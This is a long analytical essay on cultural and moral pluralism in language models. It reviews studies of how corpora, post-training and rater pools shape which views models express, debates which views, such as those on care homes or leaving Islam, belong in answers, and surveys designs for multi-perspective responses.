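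A language's share of a corpus is also only a rough guide to the moral views in it. Many Nigerians and Indians write in English, and an American advice column translated into Hindi counts as Hindi. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an experiment by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on English text with Japanese moral norms outperformed one fine-tuned on Japanese text with Western norms. The experiment concerned post-training, but it suggests that adding Hindi pages to a corpus would help only if they contain views that Hindi speakers hold.

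Quality filters can remove views without changing the mix of languages. Suppose a Hindi crawl contains 1,000 pages on caring for parents: 700 news and encyclopedia articles, and 300 sermons and family forum posts. A filter that keeps 20% of the articles and 5% of the rest leaves 140 articles and 15 sermons and posts, so the sermons and posts fall from 30% of the pages to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but a developer could get real ones without training a model, by labeling the views in a sample of pages before and after filtering. Finding out whether the loss affects a model's answers would still require training two models, one on the filtered pages and one on the unfiltered pages.

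### Models from different countries

Researchers outside the companies can't change a model's training corpus, but they can compare models whose makers chose different corpora. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. This avoids asking a model for its opinions directly. The researchers labelled the figures using a set of 61 tags, such as support for minority groups or for nationalization, and compared the average ratings for each tag.

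Models from Western countries rated figures associated with equality, human rights and multiculturalism more favorably than models from Arab countries did. Ratings also differed by prompt language, but the effects of language and model origin are hard to separate because the researchers prompted each model only in languages it supports. The Arabic average, for example, includes Jais and Silma, two Arabic-oriented models with some of the most extreme positions, while the French average includes neither.

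The comparison among American models is easier to interpret because all of them answered in English. In answers collected in late 2024, Google's Gemini was more favorable than the others to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Neither the prompt language nor the maker's country can explain that difference, so it presumably comes from the companies' choices of text, examples, ratings or rules. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, and their study can't show which of these choices matters. Opinions of politicians are also only indirect evidence about views on care homes.

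Czolgowski and Iyasele found no sign that models fit their home country best. They asked three small models how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and described the person by country, sex, age and education. For each description, they compared 100 answers with those of matching World Values Survey respondents. Their measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They divided it by 9, the largest possible value:

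| Model and origin | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B (US) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Slovakia stands in for Poland, which has no data in that wave. The Chinese model was farthest from the Chinese respondents. It mostly answered 7 or 8, while 52% of those respondents chose 1.

This test put only one question to small models, and its prompts named a country, so it doesn't measure the models' default position. The paper's description of Gemma also conflicts with its figures. If Gemma answered 7 for nearly every person, as the paper says, its distance from the Chinese respondents, who averaged 2.8, would be at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or about 0.47, rather than the reported 0.20. The Qwen result doesn't have this problem, and it agrees with the earlier finding that Chinese and Arabic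 training text does not guarantee a Chinese or Arab position on the values map.

The two studies are compatible because Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, while Czolgowski and Iyasele compared them with populations. A Chinese company's model can differ from American models and still reflect Chinese people's views poorly.

### Before and after post-training

An early study of narrowing, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024), compared models' output with the kind of text they had learned from. It introduced the term *generative monoculture* for output that varies less than its source data. The researchers took ten human reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads and had models review the same books. The average sentiment of the human reviews ranged from very negative to very positive, depending on the book. When a chat version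 of Llama 2 wrote the reviews, the average sentiment for most books was above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers couldn't confirm that these reviews were in the training data, but Goodreads is a likely source. If so, the model was trained on many harsh reviews but seldom wrote one. Raising the temperature or assigning a persona did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 2 before and after post-training and concluded that post-training was probably the cause. They also found that narrowing can be useful, since models' code was less varied than people's but more often correct and efficient.

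Post-training may also move opinions in a particular direction. According to *Personality testing of large language models*, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback leaned especially strongly toward the liberal views of educated and wealthy Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Rozado in which chat models leaned left while base models, which have had no post-training, were fairly neutral. The base models' scores are weak evidence of neutral views, because a model that picks options almost at random will also score near the middle.

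This can be true even though Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training moved a small Gemma model's answers away from those of both American and Japanese respondents. A model can move toward one group of Americans while moving away from the full distribution of American opinion, especially if it starts giving that group's answer almost every time.

### Example answers and their authors

Post-training has several steps, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't show which one caused a change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters repeatedly during post-training. It used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

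The researchers first trained each base model on one of two sets of example answers, WildChat or Alpaca. With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point, while the supportive share rose by 15. The models had come to resemble their examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The examples had similar effects on Llama, which comes from an American company, and Qwen, which comes from a Chinese one.

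Language models wrote the answers in both sets. WildChat consists of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca is synthetic. A developer who uses them to teach a model to follow instructions therefore also passes on another model's habits in discussing immigration, much more directly than through AI-written pages in a web crawl. But the two sets contain different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers. A cleaner test would have people in Lagos and an existing model answer the same questions, then train one copy of a base model on each set of answers.

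The classification also doesn't separate "neutral" answers that set out several views fairly from those that decline to discuss the subject. WildChat's effect could therefore be a wider range of views, a narrower one, or a mixture of the two.

### Ratings, and the answers people rate

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on widely used preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. No stance on abortion shifted by more than 13 points, but one of the three algorithms raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points, more than the Alpaca examples had raised support for immigration. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is fair for abortion but not for climate change.

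They argue that the changes are small because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If two answers both tell a daughter that the choice is hers, a rater who believes the daughter has a duty to her mother can only choose the better-written one.

To test this, the researchers generated one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answers in the other. This is close to giving the same model to different raters, though the raters are artificial. The effect depended on the algorithm:

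- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, a standard algorithm for RLHF, hardly changed the model's stance on immigration in either version, because it penalises moving far from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised the supportive share by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only partway toward opposition.

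Raters' values can therefore shape a model, but only if the answers they see express different values and the algorithm lets the model change enough.

Developers and researchers have meanwhile made the raters themselves more diverse. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare three public datasets:

| | HH (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
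|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a balanced sample | None | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

PRISM was a large step forward in 2024, with participants from 75 countries who often chose to discuss values. But they wrote almost entirely in English, and they rated answers from models with similar default positions. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, added languages and deliberately varied the answers, but its participants came from five countries, none of them in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

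Zhang and colleagues had first surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each of 60 everyday requests, such as travel advice, participants chose between a default Llama answer and three others, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, the answers of 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side of the values map, a range that contained only 41% of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

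The researchers then tested whether training could move a model toward each end of the two value dimensions. They used the same rater throughout, a GPT-4o judge told which value to prefer, and changed the answers it chose between. When the judge chose between PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat the model without fine-tuning only slightly more often than chance. When it chose between answers that one model had written to express deliberately different values, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

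The same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from a consistent rater but not whether Indian users would like the outcome. A researcher could test the effect of real raters by training copies of one model on choices by raters from different countries, using the same prompts and candidate answers. Community Alignment makes this easier because at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

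### Written rules

Testing the effect of a model's training principles requires two copies of the model that differ only in those principles. One copy might be trained to respect personal autonomy and the other to respect family obligations. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues that comes fairly close to this. Training on principles gathered from the public reduced bias on nine social dimensions and left general ability almost unchanged. But the bias benchmark measured social stereotypes, so the result doesn't show whether the principles changed which moral views the model presented.

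Governments also regulate models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. All the models refused more often when prompted in Chinese, but the language mattered less than where the model came from. Pan and Xu caution that these results don't prove that regulation caused the refusals. A model may also refuse a question it could answer, while an inaccurate answer could come from censored training data.

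### Missing views and suppressed views

A view is *missing* if the model can't state it accurately under any prompt, and *suppressed* if the model can state it but seldom does so unless asked. Adding a missing view to the model requires new text from people who hold it. A suppressed view may need only a different prompt, better example answers or more varied candidate answers for rating. Adding text about a suppressed view could achieve little, because the same post-training would suppress it again. Asking a model for a missing view is riskier than asking for a suppressed one, because the model may make up a plausible but inaccurate version.

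Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of suppression. When they sampled four separate answers to an everyday request, at least one of the four expressed traditional values in 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. When they instead asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", without naming any, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently write such answers already. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite related work by Meister and colleagues, who found that models able to describe a group's range of opinion often failed to reproduce it when answering as members of that group.

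But these tests use broad categories. A model that can write a "traditional" answer about care homes may still lack information about how families in Kano divide the work between brothers. Zewail and her colleagues measured the largest errors for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, which suggests that some knowledge is missing, although their prompts don't prove it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that post-training, especially the example answers, has the most influence on which of several well-documented views a model presents by default. Bhatia and colleagues changed the examples while holding the base model fixed, and no study has isolated the effect of the corpus as cleanly. However, their models were small, and they left the effects of the corpus for later work. A single model can also answer differently depending on the language of the prompt, which suggests that some of the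 corpus's influence survives post-training. For views that few people have written about online, the corpus is the more likely source of skew, because changing the ratings cannot supply facts the model never learned.

Free-list elicitation can test each of Society B's four omitted views separately. If the lists include the eldest son's duty to take the parent in, with the correct reasons, the developer can work on prompts and example answers. If no list includes the view that a home is acceptable only when the family lacks the skill, the next step is to ask people in Society B to write about it.

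## Deciding which missing views belong in an answer

Suppose the developer can now supply all four of Society B's missing views on care homes. Adding them seems harmless. But an audit of a real society may also find people who think it is acceptable for a family to beat a daughter-in-law who refuses to nurse her husband's mother. The developer can't use a coverage score to decide whether to include this view, because someone has to choose which views count before the score can be calculated.

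### What makes an answer reasonable

The usual starting point is Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer as one with either suggestive but inconclusive evidence or significant public support. They distinguish this from a *correct* answer, which people can conclusively verify or which the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with. Developers may also impose restrictions, for example for safety.

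An answer can therefore count as reasonable through support alone. Answers to moral questions usually have to qualify mainly through support, because people who disagree about what children owe their parents often also disagree about what would count as evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling a population and setting a minimum level of support, but they do not specify which population or what level.

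These choices can reverse the result. Take the view that adult children have no duty to care for an ill parent, and suppose the developer requires 5% support. The World Values Survey counts for the Netherlands and China then give opposite results, depending on whom the developer counts:

| Population | Share denying the duty | Reasonable at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 54% | Yes |
| China | Under 1% | No |
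| Both, each country counting equally | About 27% | Yes |
| Both, each person counting equally | Under 2% | No |

The last two rows use the same survey answers. China has almost 80 times as many people as the Netherlands, so counting people equally removes a view that most Dutch respondents hold.

If the population is China alone, the definition comes close to making the duty a correct answer, since 98% of respondents affirm it, and a model would then not need to mention any other answer. The condition that people of various backgrounds must agree may prevent this, but only if the developer polls people outside China or treats differences within China as sufficient.

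### Four rules and a hard case

Filial duty is a fairly gentle test, since few of the views about it call for violence. Leaving a religion is harder. Suppose a student in Cairo asks a model whether it would be wrong for her to leave Islam, and an audit finds four views:

- Leaving is a matter of conscience, and nobody should penalise it.
- Leaving is a grave sin, but only God may punish it.
- A family should break off contact with someone who leaves.
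- The state should execute someone who leaves and refuses to return.

A developer could include whichever views are prevalent in the user's country. In *The World's Muslims* (2013), the Pew Research Center reported that 74% of Egyptian Muslims wanted Islamic law to be the law of the land, and that 86% of these supported the death penalty for leaving Islam. That is about 64% of all Egyptian Muslims. In Indonesia the figures were 72% and 18%, or about 13% of Muslims. Pew asked only people who favoured Islamic law about the penalty, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. With a threshold of 20%, support for the penalty would belong in an answer for Cairo but not in one for Jakarta. This rule reflects the views the user is likely to meet locally, but it gives a majority more room the more it has discouraged other opinions.

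Choosing views by worldwide prevalence keeps the first view, which has many supporters outside Egypt. It also gives users in Cairo and Oslo the same list and leaves out the views of small communities. Jehovah's Witnesses, who generally cut off baptised members who leave, number about nine million, or roughly 0.1% of the world's population. Someone raised among them would get an answer that omits the view most likely to affect her life.

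A third rule is to include views that a tradition's own scholars endorse. This favours views with carefully argued reasons, but the developer must still choose which scholars to consult. For centuries, jurists of the main Sunni schools held that an adult man who leaves Islam and refuses to repent should be executed. The Iraqi scholar Taha Jabir al-Alwani argued in *Apostasy in Islam* (2011) that neither the Quran nor the Prophet's practice supports an earthly penalty for a change of belief alone. Other modern scholars defend the classical ruling. Consulting scholars would therefore show the student a dispute that she could not see in a national percentage. But a person who has stopped believing has no standing among a religion's scholars, so the rule may leave out the view closest to her own.

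Human rights can limit which views an answer includes, but they don't supply the missing views. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to change one's religion, which rules out the penalty in the fourth view. The second view is compatible with the article, and the third is too in most cases, since adults may generally choose whom they see. The declaration's authority outside the West is disputed, but the dispute isn't simply between the West and Islam. In 1948 Saudi Arabia objected to the clause on changing religion, while Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended it with a verse from the Quran.

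The length of the list of rights also matters. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls treats only a short list of urgent rights, including the right to life and some liberty of conscience, as binding on every society. He imagines a decent Muslim society that tolerates other faiths but reserves its highest offices for Muslims. His list would allow this, while the Universal Declaration calls for equal access to public service. Many liberal critics thought his list far too short.

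Even with an agreed list, a developer has to decide what the limit applies to. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* calls for rights-based constraints on which perspectives systems may surface, weight or act on. These are different decisions, because executing the student would violate her rights but telling her that some people support such executions does not.

### Rawls's reasonable pluralism

Developers sometimes borrow the word "reasonable" from Rawls, who meant something quite different by it. He considered *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) the best statement of his view. *Reasonable pluralism* is his name for the fact that free institutions normally lead people to adopt many conflicting but reasonable doctrines about religion, philosophy and morality. To count as reasonable, a doctrine must accept constitutional democracy and the idea of legitimate law, however popular it is.

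Reasonable people offer one another fair terms of cooperation as equals and keep to them if others do. They also accept what Rawls calls the *burdens of judgment*, the ordinary reasons why careful people reach different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists examples such as conflicting evidence, vague concepts and differences in life experience. Under Rawls's *criterion of reciprocity*, reasonable people who propose basic terms for their society must think that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept those terms without being manipulated or pressured.

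Rawls's example is close to the hard case. Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead. Rawls requires more than understanding. The reasons for denying someone religious liberty must be ones that this person could reasonably accept as an equal. He concludes that public law does not recognise heresy or apostasy as crimes. The fourth view therefore fails his test. The second passes, and the third can pass as long as the family respects the student's rights as a citizen.

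Rawls applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss fundamental political questions. He explicitly exempts the media and what he calls the background culture, which includes churches and universities. He also says that the same principles of toleration apply to reasonable and unreasonable doctrines. A chatbot that discusses religion with a student is more like a newspaper or a teacher than a supreme court. A developer who drops a view because Rawls would call it unreasonable is using his test to decide what people may hear, which he did not design it to do.

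Critics find the test itself parochial. Rawls draws his political ideas from those implicit in the public culture of constitutional democracies, so people in a society without such a culture can fairly ask why its assumptions should bind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jürgen Habermas and James Bohman object that he builds too much moral content into the idea of a reasonable person. *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West* (2021) argues that two parts of his theory conflict, because he starts from the institutions of modern states when he discusses liberal democracies but views non-Western societies simply through Islam as a set of beliefs.

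Defenders of the test can point out how little it demands of people's private morality. Rawls names India and Israel among the democracies that need an idea of public reason. In a 1998 letter printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he says that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam can support constitutional democracy without being liberal themselves. He treats secular moral arguments like religious ones. He also denies that moral autonomy, the ideal of critically examining one's own deepest ends, is a political value, because many religious citizens may reject it. Rawls therefore gives no special support to an answer that tells everyone to "decide what is right for you". He even allows a traditional division of labour between men and women in the family, provided it is fully voluntary and doesn't result from or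 lead to injustice.

Rawls's standard is more open to religious and traditional lives than its critics sometimes suggest. But if it were used to choose views for an answer in Egypt, it would exclude one that a majority of Muslims there appeared to hold in Pew's survey. The resulting list might reflect Rawls's ideal of debate more than the views Egyptians hold.

### Dissenters inside the society

The strongest objection to adding local views comes from the people who would have to live under them. Suppose the developer fills the gap with "In Egyptian culture, people who leave Islam deserve death." That sentence presents the view of a survey majority as the view of the whole country, leaving out more than a third of Egyptian Muslims, the country's Christians, and anyone who has left Islam. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may reproduce what appears to be a country's dominant norm while overlooking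 substantial disagreement. The sentence would also mislead the student about the law, since no Egyptian statute makes leaving Islam a capital crime.

Surveys can also undercount dissenters. A woman who has secretly left Islam has good reason not to tell an interviewer. Writers who dissent openly can be punished. Mahmoud Mohammed Taha, a Sudanese religious thinker, argued from within Islam for equality and freedom of belief, and Sudan's government hanged him in 1985 after an appeal court declared him an apostate. His student Abdullahi An-Na'im continued the argument in exile, and Rawls cites An-Na'im's work as an example of how a religious tradition can support constitutional democracy. An answer that included only views with enough support in Sudan in 1985 might have left out Taha's.

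As one remedy, whenever developers add a society's majority moral view, they could also look for dissenters and include their position even if it is too rare to meet the usual threshold. This rule should apply whichever way the dissenters differ from the majority. Some are stricter, like the minority of Indonesian Muslims who favour the death penalty, or Dutch people who believe that children must care for their parents at home.

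This remedy can exaggerate dissent. An answer that gives equal space to a position held by 64% and one held by 2% creates false balance, which Sorensen and colleagues identify as a risk of Overton pluralism. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but add that language models struggled to do this at the time. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that when a system gives its components equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase that perspective's influence without any change in opinion. If an answer offers the student three versions of "follow your conscience" and one sentence about sin, it gives her a false picture of opinion in Cairo.

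The choice of dissenters also needs care. Exiles who write in English are the easiest to find, and their books may be the only dissenting works in the training corpus. But a reformist preacher in Cairo may disagree with them about almost everything except the penalty. Interviews within the country would help, but only if the developer can protect the participants.

### Whether screening decides the dispute in advance

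The opposite objection is that a liberal screen settles the question before anyone has debated it. If only people who accept equal religious liberty count as reasonable, all reasonable people will agree that the state may not punish apostasy. A believer who thinks law should follow God's command loses the argument by definition. Rawls openly calls such doctrines politically unreasonable and writes that "within political liberalism nothing more need be said."

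Forst (2017), in *Political Liberalism*, interprets the screen as a moral standard with its own grounds. On his Kantian reading of Rawls, a doctrine is reasonable if it shares the essentials of liberal justice, which theorists must define and justify independently of any such doctrine. This answers the charge that the standard merely reflects Western habits. It doesn't make the screen neutral, because the developer has still decided against anyone who rejects the argument for those essentials.

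Objections to the screen also come from within the West. In his 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel argued that liberal public reason is too restrictive and can't oppose slavery without relying on a fuller moral view. Rawls replied that rejecting slavery is a clear case of protecting equal basic liberties. Both want the theory to rule out slavery, so neither is asking for a standard without moral content.

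Some screening of views is hard to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rule against murder doesn't need the approval of people who wish to murder. But philosophers have proposed looser screens than Rawls's. Gerald Gaus asks what actual people would be justified in believing after a respectable amount of good reasoning from their own commitments. Bohman would include everyone affected who is willing to engage in respectful dialogue. A jurist who defended the death penalty with careful scriptural arguments and listened to replies might pass Bohman's test.

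The usual objection to these looser screens is that the people they admit may be too varied ever to agree on common rules. This is a serious problem for a theory of legitimate law but much less of one for a list of views, because the people whose views are listed don't have to agree. A developer therefore has less reason than a legislator to adopt the strict screen. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that thinkers such as Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls want genuine value conflicts to remain visible in deliberation.

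Omission can also harm the people the screen is meant to protect. If the answer leaves out the third and fourth views, the student may tell her family without knowing how they could react. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* suggests that systems can present harmful or oppressive perspectives as risks, objections or boundary conditions instead of giving them an equal part in the deliberation. Here, the answer would tell her that some people support violence against those who leave and that she should consider her safety before telling anyone. Supporters of the penalty could still rightly complain of unequal treatment. The developer has to defend that inequality with a moral argument, such as the student's right to life, and shouldn't call it neutrality.

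### Reporting a view and endorsing it

A model can report that most Egyptian Muslims in Pew's survey supported the death penalty for leaving Islam and, in the same answer, reject the view that people who leave Islam deserve death. The report is a claim about opinion, which evidence can show to be true or false, while the view itself is a moral claim. Mentioning an offensive view therefore doesn't amount to approving of it, which removes the simplest reason for leaving such views out.

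Readers who want to understand why people hold a view need more than a report that they hold it. A model could borrow a form of argument that Rawls calls *conjecture*. A speaker reasons from what she believes are other people's basic doctrines and openly says that she doesn't assert those premises herself. Rawls uses it to persuade people that their own doctrines allow them to support a reasonable political order, and he insists that it be sincere and not manipulative. To explain support for punishing apostasy, a model could say that classical Islamic jurists relied on a reported saying of the Prophet and often compared apostasy to treason, while making clear that this is their reasoning, not its own. It should also correct factual errors. For example, the Quran condemns apostasy but specifies no earthly punishment for it, although some believers think it does.

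Distinguishing between reporting a view and endorsing it doesn't fully settle whether an answer should include it. Listing a view under a heading such as "reasonable perspectives" endorses it to some degree, even if the sentence begins with "some people believe". Giving it more space or putting it first can do the same. Reporting a view can also have unintended effects. For example, a brother who wants to threaten his sister may quote the 64% figure and ignore the rest. Leaving out the figure would make that harder but leave the sister less well informed. The better choice depends on who is asking and why, which a developer often can't know.

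Reporting views also doesn't answer a request for advice. If the student asks whether she deserves to die, a survey of opinions would be cruel, and the model should tell her that she doesn't. On the care home question, a developer has much better grounds for reporting the views and leaving the judgment to the family, since decent people in Chengdu and Rotterdam act on different answers without denying anyone's basic rights. A developer can therefore use a broad rule for the views a model reports and a much narrower one for those it presents as acceptable guidance. The broad rule can rely on prevalence in the relevant society and a deliberate search for dissenters, and the narrower one on human rights. If developers published the population, threshold and exclusions they used, people in Cairo could at least challenge the choices others had made about their debate.

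## Building answers that show many views

After deciding which views belong in an answer about care homes, a developer still needs a system that writes them. Researchers have tried designs ranging from one extra sentence in the prompt to a team of seven models, and nearly all report some improvement. These gains are weak evidence of how well a design would serve readers in Chengdu or Kano, partly because GPT-4 wrote several of the lists of views used for scoring. For each design, it matters who supplies the views and what limits their range.

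### Asking one model for a list

The simplest design adds an instruction to the prompt. *Modular Pluralism* used "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives" as a baseline for its more elaborate system. The model supplies every view, so the answer can include only views that the model has learned and the instruction brings out. The instruction didn't reliably improve coverage. It often produced a rigid answer with one side, the other side and a conclusion, a format that doesn't fit a debate with nine views.

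More specific requests can work better, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta found when they asked for four answers with diverse values. Free-list elicitation is another option and requires only a few more queries.

### Turning a model's lists into training data

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ValuePrism, a dataset of moral considerations, a few months before the *Roadmap* defined Overton pluralism. ValuePrism covers 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgments. For each situation, GPT-4 listed relevant values, rights and duties, stated whether each one supported or opposed the act, and explained why. The dataset contains 218,000 of these items, about seven per situation.

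People wrote the situations, but GPT-4 supplied all the considerations, so the researchers warn that the data may be limited to the values of certain majority groups. Three crowdworkers judged each item in a tenth of the data, and all three approved of the item 91% of the time. Invited to add anything missing, workers did so in only 0.35% of cases. In a second check, 613 people from varied social groups, all living in the United States, judged 683 items, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

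The approval rate is good evidence that the items make sense, but weak evidence about what GPT-4 left out. Adding an item takes effort, and someone who has just read seven plausible considerations may not think of an eighth. An American panel is also unlikely to notice if the eldest son's duty to take in his mother is missing. The researchers compared the dataset with an outside list, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and found 40 of its 41 rights. A similar comparison with the duties in Confucian or Islamic ethics would test a part of the dataset that this check didn't cover.

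The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism. It generates 100 candidate items for a situation, discards those it scores as irrelevant and removes near-duplicates. For "Gambling with my boss", its output includes professionalism, loyalty and a duty to uphold company policies, which count against the act, and personal enjoyment, which counts in favor. These items are only parts of moral views, so a developer would still have to turn them into complete positions that a person might express.

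People preferred lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's 58% of the time overall and 71% of the time for coverage. But Kaleido's lists were longer. When a version was set to produce about 11 items, compared with GPT-4's seven, people preferred it for coverage 86% of the time. GPT-4 wrote one short batch per situation, while Kaleido selected from 100 candidates, so Kaleido probably drew on more of what GPT-4 had written across all 31,000 situations. That makes its lists broader than a single GPT-4 answer, but it doesn't show that they contain views GPT-4 could not have listed.

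Kaleido's filter could even narrow the range of views. It learned to score an item as relevant if GPT-4 had listed it for that situation, so it might remove a duty that GPT-4 seldom mentioned. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who found an item relevant.

Later researchers used ValuePrism or Kaleido to train, score or analyze three of the systems described below. A view that GPT-4 left out in 2023 could therefore go unnoticed in several studies.

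### Rewarding a model for coverage

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give many views without being told to. They first removed repeated items from ValuePrism and had a language model add views until each situation had at least five. They call the resulting views "human reference perspectives", although language models wrote them.

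Training then had three steps:

1. A larger model wrote 16,000 example answers from the reference views, and the small model learned their format, a list of views followed by a summary.
2. The small model wrote several answers to each situation, and a program matched each listed view with at most one reference view of similar meaning.
3. Each answer received a reward, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

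In simplified form, the reward is:

R = 1.5 × (matched reference views / all reference views) + 0.3 × (distinct views / listed views) + format score

The reward also limits the range of views. Suppose an answer about care homes lists six views, two of which are near-duplicates, and matches three of five reference views. Its reward, leaving out the format score, is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 5/6 = 1.15. Adding the eldest son's duty, which is missing from the reference, raises the reward by less than 0.01. Adding a fourth reference view instead would raise it by about 0.3. The model therefore has almost no incentive to mention a view that the reference omits.

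Without the part of the reward that favors distinct views, one model kept making its answers longer to raise its coverage. Giving that part too much weight lowered coverage.

On Fu and colleagues' own test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27.3 out of 100 when a prompt asked for many perspectives and 47.2 after training. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 with such a prompt. But both the training data and this test came from lists generated by GPT-4. The researchers also used an adapted version of OvertonBench, with views from American participants and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. On that test, the trained model scored 0.428, up from 0.337 with a prompt, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Training helped on both tests, but the small model no longer outscored GPT-5.4 when the views came from people. Neither test measured coverage of a non-Western society's views.

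### Adding models of other communities

*Modular Pluralism* represents different communities with six copies of a small Mistral model, each trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or social media. When a user asks a question, all six models comment on it, and a larger model summarizes the comments in one answer. Developers can add a model for a missing community without retraining the others.

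With ChatGPT as the larger model, the system's answers covered 50% more of the values in ValuePrism than the best baseline's did, but still only about 29% of them. Five human judges also preferred the system's answers to those of a model prompted for diversity.

The default community models learned mostly from American and other Western sources, and the results reflect this. In a separate test of distributional pluralism on GlobalOpinionQA, the system's distance from survey answers fell by 26% for the United States but only 9% for Nigeria. The researchers then trained one model per continent on descriptions of cultural norms. Adding the African model reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers by an average of 6.7%, and adding the Asian one reduced it for Japanese and Indian answers by 5.2%. Training on descriptions of a region's norms can therefore bring the system closer to the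 views of people there, though a single model for all of Africa can't represent a disagreement between families in Lagos and Nairobi.

Using the political and continental models together also raised ChatGPT's coverage of ValuePrism from 0.29 to 0.38. The gain may not reflect a wider cultural range, because the larger pool also produced more comments and GPT-4's lists don't show whether the added values were African, Asian or neither. Adding an equal number of Western models would help separate the effect of new communities from that of more text.

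Views can also disappear in the summary. On average, the final answer reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences didn't follow from any comment. If a model of Society B mentioned the eldest son's duty and the summary treated it like an average comment, the user would have only an even chance of seeing it. The larger model could also describe the duty as a cultural expectation instead. This design costs more to run than a single prompt because every community model must reply to each question, and each new community needs a suitable collection of text.

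### Profiles and personas taken from people

*Dynamic Moral Profiling*, from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, uses the reasons that Reddit commenters gave for their verdicts. It addresses the models' reliance on a narrower set of values than people use. The researchers counted how often each of 60 values appeared in all the commenters' reasons. For each topic, such as family, they then obtained a separate set of frequencies:

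G_topic ~ Dirichlet(10 × G_all)

A Dirichlet distribution produces sets of shares that add up to 1. Here the shares center on the overall frequencies, and a concentration parameter of 10 means that a topic's shares can differ moderately from them. For a story with 30 human judgments, the system draws 30 profiles, each with a few weighted values, such as responsibility at 0.5, harmony at 0.3 and honesty at 0.2. It then asks the model to judge the story once with each profile.

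The share of model replies that called an act acceptable had differed from the share of people who did by an average of 22 percentage points. That gap fell to 8 points overall, and from 31 to 5 on the most disputed stories. The ten most common values fell from 82% to 51% of the model's mentions, compared with 35% of people's.

Pooling ten models reduced the difference only to 22 points, from about 25 for the best single models. Describing the commenters' age and gender didn't help, and neither did profiles based on the broad categories of moral foundations theory. The specific values in people's reasons were much more useful than a larger panel of models.

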